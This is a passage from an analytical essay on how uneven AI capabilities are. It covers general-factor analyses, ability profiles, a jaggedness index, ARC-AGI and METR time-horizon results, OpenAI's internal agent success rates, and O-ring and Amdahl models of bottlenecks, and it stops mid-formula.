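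Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, which he interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. Most of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. Once a nearly equal-weighted average of five scores is subtracted, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation must be near −0.25, and his is −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. The same pairs stood out when he removed the time trend instead, so they may reflect a real division between hard reasoning and the routine execution of steps.

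Even a perfect general factor would not show that weak abilities catch up, because correlation does not measure how fast each ability improves. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 34 points a year in competition mathematics and by nine in general knowledge, although the benchmarks are closely correlated. General knowledge had less room to rise, however. Finding out whether gaps are closing requires comparing the levels of particular abilities.

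### Ability-by-ability profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard map of human abilities, and tested models on each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
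- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, though *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a later paper that discusses the same results, gives GPT-5's score as 58%. The models did well on tasks that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. Karpathy similarly complains that a model forgets what it learned in one conversation as soon as another starts.

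The total score is an equally weighted average of ten abilities, so it is a poor guide to whether the weak ones are catching up. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term storage would score 90%. The 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could mean that all ten abilities rose by 30 points each, or that three rose from 0% to 100% and the other seven did not change.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a stricter procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Its ten faculties, which include attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, overlap only partly with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. The researchers would test a system on each faculty with private tasks checked by an outside party, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.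 They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The tests that existed when the paper was written could not produce these profiles, so the ones it shows are for hypothetical systems. The paper reports large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so models may have seen the answers. The profiles are also limited by their unit, the percentage of people a system outperforms. A system that outperforms everyone on some faculty stays at 100% however much it improves, so a profile can show a weak ability reaching the human level but not how far ahead the strong ones are by then.

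Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled real systems using existing benchmarks. They had two language models rate about 19,500 test items from 0 to 5 on how much each item demands of various abilities. A statistical model then estimated each system's abilities from the items it passed and failed. They compare this with the high jump, where knowing an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing she cleared 85% of her attempts. The table shows averages over six systems, three from Google and three small ones from OpenAI.

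| Ability | Accuracy on items that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

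The six profiles have nearly the same shape, and the abilities differ from one another much more than the systems do. This is the case described above, where models correlate strongly and share the same odd profile.

The size of the gaps is less certain. Accuracy ranges only from 46% to 65%, while the estimated levels range from 0.29 to 5.59. Most of that spread comes from how the statistical model attributes failures on items that need several abilities at once, and its estimates are least reliable at separating the three abilities at the bottom of the table. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that a demand of level 4 on one ability equals a demand of level 4 on another, so the estimates are better suited to comparing two systems on planning than to concluding that planning is weaker than language. They tested no people, so the profile is not relative to human performance.

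Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from ones psychologists use to isolate basic abilities. They also tested people, though only about ten. In one test, the player opens boxes in search of a hidden token and must avoid boxes that cannot contain it. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on a hard version that showed the boxes as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and text, although the text added no new information. It seems to have more trouble working from an image than keeping track of the boxes.

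Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, showed a similar reversal. The models did better when letters and symbols replaced the shapes. People got 81% right on the picture version in an earlier study, but nine volunteers got only about 44% right on the symbol version. The models' scores on the picture version barely correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), so it may test an ability that the general factor misses. But with at most ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.6 to 0.7.

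### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues offer a way to track whether a profile is becoming smoother. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's scores after each has been expressed in human standard deviations above or below the human average:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ).

Here N is the number of tests, zᵢ is the model's standing on test i, and z̄ is the average of those standings. J is zero when the model has the same standing relative to people on every test. With two tests, J is half the distance between the two standings.

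Morris and colleagues calculate this for two generations of Gemini, using a 15-question mathematics competition and the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The last row applies their formula to a model that answers everything correctly.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 of 15 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 of 15 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |
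| A model with perfect scores | 15 of 15 (+2.50) | 100% (+1.57) | 0.47 |

J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the weak ability improved more than the strong one. This was almost inevitable on these two tests, since Gemini 3 Pro had less than one mathematics question left to gain, while its puzzle score could still rise by 25 points. Every model that masters both tests will have a J of 0.47, however its other abilities have changed.

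Different tests would give a different answer. Suppose clock reading replaced the puzzles. GPT-5.4 was about 40 points behind people on ClockBench, so if the human standard deviation were 10 points (an invented figure), it would be almost four standard deviations below the human average. Morris and colleagues suggest capping standings at 3 standard deviations in either direction, so this would count as −3. A model with that result and a perfect mathematics score would have a J of 2.75 and look far more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

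The cut-off keeps one extreme result from dominating the index, but it also hides the kind of growth that this dispute is about. If one ability is 3 standard deviations above the human average and another is 30, both count as 3 and the profile looks perfectly smooth. The index could therefore fall to zero while the gap between the strongest abilities and the rest was still widening. The comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics score is relative to experts. Comparing with ordinary adults instead would presumably raise both models' mathematics scores and make their profiles more jagged. Morris and colleagues present the two-test version as an illustration and do not endorse these particular benchmarks.

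### Weak points that closed within months

The best evidence for catching up comes from tests on which the leading models went from failure to near-perfect scores.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at release, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

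The average person in the sample that Morris and colleagues used scored 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below that in 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored far above it in July 2026. AI thus caught up with the average person on a test that had been hard for AI and fairly easy for people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier puzzles with small games, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that people can solve all of them. The high score on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore not enough to show that AI had caught up in abstract reasoning.

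The new gap then began to close even faster than the old one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each public game, and found some failures that both models shared and others that only one of them had. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game.

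Which figure describes GPT-6 Astra's ability depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what still looked like weak reasoning was difficulty handling a long record of moves, which well-designed software could reduce.

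The FrontierMath comparison needs caution because the test changed. Tier 4 launched with 50 problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty problem can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the early scores may have been somewhat too low, but this cannot explain much of the rise. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

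These cases show that a score near zero need not mark a lasting limit. They are weaker evidence that abilities catch up on their own. Each test was famous and could be scored by computer, so developers had a reason to work on the weakness and a way to measure success. We would expect this pattern in Epoch AI's contingent world, but a deep world would produce the same scores.

### Tests made of failures

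New weaknesses may also keep appearing because people look for them. Humanity's Last Exam, on which scores rose so steeply within a year, is a clear example. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the exam's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. Because of this design, scores were low when the exam came out in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8%.

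Such a filter can make progress look much faster. Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the makers build their exam from the 100 it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on the exam. A year later, its successor can answer the same 900 questions and 50 more, so it scores 50%. On the original 1,000 questions, the score rose only from 90% to 95%.

A filtered exam makes models look weaker than they are when it is released, which encourages sceptics, and makes their later progress look faster than it is, which encourages believers in exponential growth. The same distortion can arise without deliberate filtering. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, the well-known tests at any moment will tend to be the ones that models fail.

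Better evidence would come from tests that nobody chose for their difficulty to AI. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come closer, because psychologists designed the originals for people, decades before language models existed. The versions of these tests that were hard for people tended to be hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro too. The two models' rank correlations with people (0.72 and 0.79) were about as high as the typical correlation between two people (0.79). For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. If this result holds with more than 11 volunteers, the strongest models of late 2025 were already less jagged than the rest, in the sense that their pattern of difficulty was more like the human one.

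The evidence from creative work is less encouraging. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested how many distinct, sensible ideas models could produce on scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The results correlated at 0.76 with those on a similar test with general questions. That is a strong correlation, but it leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained even though the two tasks are nearly the same. The stronger models were also more uneven, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others. Part of this unevenness may arise because the number of ideas has no upper limit, so a model that averages 30 has more room to vary than one that averages five. The models were mostly from 2025 or earlier.

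The workplace profiles show that some weak abilities can catch up while others lag. The systems that Prunty and colleagues tested differed little in knowledge and language, where all of them were already strong. They differed most in planning, one of the weak abilities, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a level of 4.25 and the next-best system, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 2.37. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal scales because it is within one ability. Instrumental reasoning and object permanence did not improve in the same way and were still among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities. Prunty and colleagues suggest that recent progress in agents has come more from better coordination of whole tasks than from better reasoning about objects and how they interact.

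## Whether gains on automatically checked tasks carry over to open-ended work

The tests on which models caught up fastest, from visual puzzles to research mathematics, mostly had answers that a program could check, but much paid work has no such answers. Lee contrasts benchmark tasks, which are well defined, self-contained and easy to grade, with workplace tasks, which often depend on other tasks and people and whose goals may change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about whether a workplace task was done well.

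The steep curves for programming and mathematics are a reason to expect rapid progress in fields such as management and law only if skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. It might also carry over late or only partially, so that AI improves at open-ended work as fast as at programming but a few years behind, or improves much more slowly. These two cases can look alike for a while, although they lead to very different forecasts.

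### What METR's tasks leave out

METR listed the differences between its tasks and real work in its original 2025 paper, and Witkin quotes five of them. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few tasks require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few heavily penalise a single mistake. The environment changes little unless the model changes it. A programmer repairing a live payment system may face all five difficulties at once, because colleagues are editing the same code, customers keep paying and one wrong command can destroy data.

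To test whether such differences matter, METR's researchers broke them down into 16 "messiness factors" and gave a messiness score to every task that takes people at least a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's headline result, since METR accepts that the messier tasks are more like real work. He adds that the chart would then never have become so influential.

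Those scores are out of date, since they come from models of early 2025 and before. The best of those models had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Messier tasks may also be longer, in which case messiness explains only part of the low scores. The rate of improvement matters more for a forecast, and Kwa and colleagues reported in the original paper that models had improved at similar rates on the two halves. But a program scored even the messiest of these tasks, so the comparison can't show what happens when no program can judge the result.

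Witkin also argues that some of the gains on METR's suite may come from models memorising public solutions, which would not help them on other tasks. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 come from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the task families that METR used, and found public solutions for 11 of them and public tasks without solutions for another ten. When METR later excluded the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by less than one doubling, which suggests that the effect is limited.

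Work that passes an automatic check can still be unacceptable to the people who have to use it. METR's February 2026 progress report cites another METR note about SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs, in which a program runs tests on each proposed change. According to the note, many changes that pass would not be merged into a project's main code. The tests can show that a fault has been fixed, but the project's developers also have to maintain the new code. They might reject it if it is bloated and awkward, as Karpathy complains code from agents is.

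### Tasks that need a human judge

In their November update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. This task is demanding because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and no program can check whether that choice was good. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

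The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results are consistent only if a design could meet the bar without being useful, perhaps because it made sense but measured nothing METR needed to know.

This is progress on open-ended work, but the two verdicts give only a ranking, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Every design takes a specialist's time, which limits how many METR can score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work. METR also tested only public models, and the companies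 may have better unreleased ones.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This weakens Karpathy's suggestion that panels of language models could judge work that no program can check, though the task did not test how well models judge anything other than arguments. Models may also only need to judge well enough for training to begin.

Some work is open-ended even though a program can score the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The score is the training time, but contestants decide for themselves what to try. Since May 2024 they have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour,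 that is roughly $2,500, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

METR had six models start from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the price METR estimated for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%. METR calls the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". A model is the cheaper choice only below this budget, which METR estimated at between $0 and $3,300 for the six models. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original.

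The models did badly in this experiment even though the result is easy to check, so checkability can't be the only thing that determines where AI is strong. Finding new ideas may itself be hard for models, especially in a contest where people have already used the easy ones. But OpenAI's models improved from no gain with GPT-5 to a real gain with GPT-5.5, and the experiment did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

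### OpenAI's agents at work

The success rates of OpenAI's agents on assignments from its research staff rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are estimates from OpenAI's November report, and they depend on who judges success. The report builds on one from September, so it presumably uses a similar procedure. According to the September report, an AI system classifies the sessions and counts a success or a failure only when it can find evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI leaves out uncertain cases. It groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

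Leaving out the uncertain cases can distort the results. If agents attempt 100 tasks, with 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases probably include a large share of the most open-ended tasks, since those least often have a definite outcome. OpenAI's figures are closer to real work than METR's, but they still mainly measure the work that somebody can check.

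A clear success may also be less complete than it looks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The November rates are strict in another way, because they cover only what agents did on their own. In September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Including assisted successes would raise the rates considerably, but it would make them a poor match for METR's tests, in which models also work alone.

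The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours when they worked alone. Both can be true, because a system that only sometimes completes a task may still be useful to a person who directs it and checks the result.

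The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are narrower tasks.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
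| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The agents did far better at communication than at writing code for inference and serving. We would expect the reverse if checkability decided everything, because tests can catch many of the faults in code, while the quality of a message to colleagues is partly a matter of taste. Companies also train their models on code more than on almost anything else. It is therefore too simple to describe the agents' performance at work as good at programming and bad at judgement. One possible reason for the result is that writing a message usually takes less time than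 changing a large system. Another is that a classifier may accept a mediocre message more readily than a program that crashes. The agents may also lack knowledge of OpenAI's private systems that no public benchmark requires.

### When the tasks change along with the models

According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on more than the quality of the models, because staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. That alone can change the overall success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring grows from 10% to 45% of the tasks between those months, the overall success rate rises from 26% to 47%.

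The bias can also go the other way, because staff who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, and its success rate can then stay level or fall even as it improves. OpenAI's September report contains signs of both effects. Use had grown notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, but staff were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks. OpenAI groups tasks by length, which removes some of the second effect but doesn't correct for a shift from one kind of work to another.

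A changing mix of tasks probably can't explain the whole rise. In the example, monitoring had to grow from a tenth of the work to almost half in seven months to produce an increase similar to OpenAI's. A better test would give each new model the same set of real assignments, which would keep the tasks realistic and the mix constant.

The most open-ended part of research hardly appears in these data, because staff seldom delegate it to agents. The September report says high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That could mean the agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to decide what to work on themselves. The researchers' accounts, which iXBT summarises, suggest that both are partly true. They said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's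 coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff think they are still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

### A gap of thirty-fold or more

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this. Naam estimated the size of the gap in his article of 21 November. METR has not measured every recent model, so he uses time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This works because each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly three to five index points. He then compares the estimated horizon with the length of real research tasks that a company's agents complete successfully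 80% of the time. For Google, he takes the data from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Benchmark-based estimate, at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI converted to a horizon, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| ECI converted to a horizon, for the leading models on 1 September | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

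The last estimate is 26.7 hours, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam thinks tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. The two companies have different models and staff but report similar figures, which strengthens his case, although both sets of figures describe AI research and may not apply to other occupations.

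The first row is the fairest comparison, since it sets a model's benchmark performance against real work by the same model. The gap is 33-fold, or about five doublings, and three measurement errors could account for part of it. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the conversion extends 10 index points beyond the last model METR measured, using 3.2 rather than five points per doubling changes the result by a factor of 2.2. Removing the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.7. Even if all three errors inflated the benchmark estimate, correcting for them would still leave the horizon on real work about four times shorter. This calculation is rough, since the errors may overlap and two of them were measured at 50% success, but it suggests that a real gap would remain.

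Naam's addendum addresses three objections, the first being that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose. This objection has some force because the index combines results from many fields, so a model could gain points in science or mathematics without being able to finish longer software tasks. Converting its score to a time horizon would then overstate the horizon, and part of the gap would come from Naam's method rather than METR's chart. Giving the same model both METR's tasks and a company's real tasks would allow a direct comparison without the index.

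Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which depends on the leading models of the day, but not the 33-fold gap, which concerns OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's gains might still carry over to real work better than its rivals' do. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not supply such data because of Anthropic's redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. He argues that the recent acceleration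 in AI progress is visible only when those models are included.

The remaining objection, about impossible tasks, could matter most at an 80% threshold. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, for example because the data they want do not exist. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope β of 1 in METR's formula, this halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. If 15% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its original length, and if 20% are, even a perfect model can't succeed on more than 80% of tasks of any length.

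People fail at tasks too. The human results that Mineault and colleagues took from METR's data imply a human 80% horizon of less than ten minutes. Those people were working on unfamiliar tasks and could give up, so researchers at OpenAI would surely do better on their own work. But the agents' 80% horizon of 12 minutes sounds much worse than it is when readers unconsciously compare it with a person who never fails. To know how far behind the agents are, we would need the success rate of skilled people on the same assignments.

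The commentator Richard Hanania cites Naam's figures in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, in reply to a critic. The critic had argued that progress is exponential and powerful AI is near, based on METR's chart, the ECI and RE-Bench, a set of long AI research tasks. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real work. Whether they also count against exponential growth depends on how the gap changes over time.

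### A delay or a divergence

Suppose the benchmark horizon is g times as long as the real one and both double every d months. Real work then trails the benchmark by a fixed time,

delay = d · log₂ g.

For a 33-fold gap, log₂ g is about 5, so the delay is about five doublings. That is about 22 months at METR's pace since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, and about two years and eight months at the slower pace since 2019. On this assumption, a supporter of the exponential view could accept all of Naam's ratios and only push the forecast dates back by two or three years.

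The forecast fails if the gap widens. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, while the real horizon starts at 12 minutes and doubles every 12 months. Extrapolating at the benchmark's pace would put the real horizon at eight hours after 21 months, but reaching that level would take more than five years. The gap would grow from 33-fold to more than 500-fold within two years. Real ability would still be growing exponentially, but the benchmark would be a bad guide to when it reached any particular level.

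Naam says the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. A rough calculation from the success rates that OpenAI published for March and October gives a more mixed result. It applies METR's formula to the two groups of tasks and treats every task as falling at the middle of its group's range, about 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes.

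| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

At 50% success, the agents' real horizon grew almost as fast as METR's has since 2023, so the gap between the two stayed nearly constant. At 80% success, the real horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. The October figure of 16 minutes is also fairly close to the 12 minutes that his ratios imply.

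The 80% row is very fragile, however, because all four success rates are below 50% and the calculation has to extend the curve a long way to reach tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. If the March rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon in March would have been under six minutes, and it would have almost tripled by October. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a firmer estimate. Naam's period is also short. At METR's pace since 2023, the horizon would double less than once between June and October, and a change in the tasks that staff handed over could hide much of that growth. A growing share of impossible tasks would make the agents appear to improve more slowly than they did, though a constant share would not affect the growth rate.

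If the difference between the two rows is real, OpenAI's agents now succeed about half the time on much longer jobs than before but have become hardly more reliable on short ones. Marcus makes a similar complaint about the 50% threshold. Researchers who can check an agent's work and discard the failures would notice rapid progress, while those who must rely on unchecked results would notice very little.

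## Whether the strongest or the weakest ability decides what AI can do

OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for inference and serving. Two people can agree on this and still disagree about how soon such agents will transform research. One expects large gains once AI is excellent at a few important tasks, while the other expects the tasks AI does poorly to limit overall progress.

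Whether the strongest or the weakest ability decides what AI can do depends on the job. Dominic Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* (2026) that the best performance matters most when one success is enough and checking is easy. A correct proof solves a mathematical problem no matter how many wrong ones came before it. The worst performance matters most when a single failure can do irreversible harm, as when a chatbot contributes to a user's psychosis. Both matter for driverless cars, which need superhuman sensing and must also avoid mistakes that no human driver would make.

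Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A program that can recognise a valid proof therefore turns a weak prover into a very good one, though this takes more computing. Without such a program, mathematicians would have to read about 95 wrong proofs to find the five good ones. With a chatbot, however, more use means more harmful answers. If it gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000 and holds a million conversations a day, it gives about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

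### When every step must succeed

Many jobs consist of several steps that all have to go well. Economists describe such jobs with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, output equals the steps' success rates multiplied together. The table applies the model to a job with ten steps, nine of which suit AI.

| | Each of nine steps | Tenth step | Whole job |
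|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Improved on its strong steps | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Improved on its weak step | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The first improvement cuts the error rate on nine steps tenfold. That would look impressive on a benchmark of those steps, but it raises the success rate of the whole job by only two percentage points, compared with almost 60 from improving the weak step.

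This calculation assumes that AI has to do everything. In Coey's version, each step goes to whoever is better at it, so output is

Q = ∏ max(qᵢ(human), qᵢ(AI)),

where qᵢ is the success rate on step i. Suppose a person succeeds at each of the ten steps 90% of the time. Alone, the person completes the job 35% of the time and the original AI system 23%. If the person takes only the tenth step, they complete it 82% of the time.

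Unevenness is an advantage here. A smoother system with the same overall success rate of 23% would succeed at each step about 86% of the time, which is worse than the person at every step, so it would contribute nothing. When work is easy to divide, people can gain a great deal from AI long before its weakest ability reaches the human level. Coey therefore considers the weakest ability a late indicator, because by the time it reaches the human level, an uneven system's other abilities will be far beyond that level.

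Dividing the work can be difficult, though. If the same job splits only into two blocks of five steps, the AI system takes the block without the weak step, the person takes the other, and together they succeed 56% of the time. If the job doesn't split at all, the person should do it alone and AI adds nothing. Someone also has to know in advance which steps AI does badly, and these often aren't the ones people find hard. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs into more separable tasks because the gains could be large, and he thinks AI may learn to hand over a task when a person would do it better.

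### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick calls the weak steps bottlenecks. He is responding to a picture by Tomas Pueyo in which AI's uneven frontier eventually grows past everything people can do, so its relative weaknesses no longer matter. Mollick thinks the frontier may be too uneven for that. AI could become superhuman in many areas and still never cover every human task, for example because it lacks lasting memory.

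His example of a small but persistent bottleneck comes from Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish the scientific consensus on a question. With careful prompting and support, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 of these reviews in two days, which would traditionally take about 12 work-years. It screened over 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them, so the weakest step prevented full automation even though most of the time was saved.

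Other bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, clinical trials still have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see whether a drug works. Testing and approval then replace discovery as the limit on new medicines.

Mollick borrows a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, who noticed that progress often stalled on one technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient". Solving it can release a sudden gain, because the rest of the system is already in place. Language models could summarise a document well for more than a year before they could make attractive slides from it, since they had to build the slides by writing code. Once Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, could draw legible text well enough, Google's NotebookLM could produce each slide as a picture. This made the ability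 to summarise far more useful, though that ability had not changed much.

The O-ring table shows why such jumps are hard to forecast. The success rate of the whole job can stay near 25% through years of improvement on the strong steps, then rise to 82% when developers fix the weak one. A flat success rate is therefore poor evidence that a job is far beyond AI. The gain is smaller when another step is also weak. If one of the nine strong steps succeeded only 50% of the time, the same fix would raise the job's success rate from 12% to only 42%. Mollick observes that every advance so far has left new places where AI needs people.

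### Speeding up part of AI research

The dispute over strong and weak abilities matters most for AI research, because faster AI research could improve every other ability. Supporters of the exponential view can argue that AI research requires only a few skills, such as programming, running experiments and optimising algorithms, and that AI is already good at much of this.

One objection is that research also has slow parts. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share f of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs

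1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

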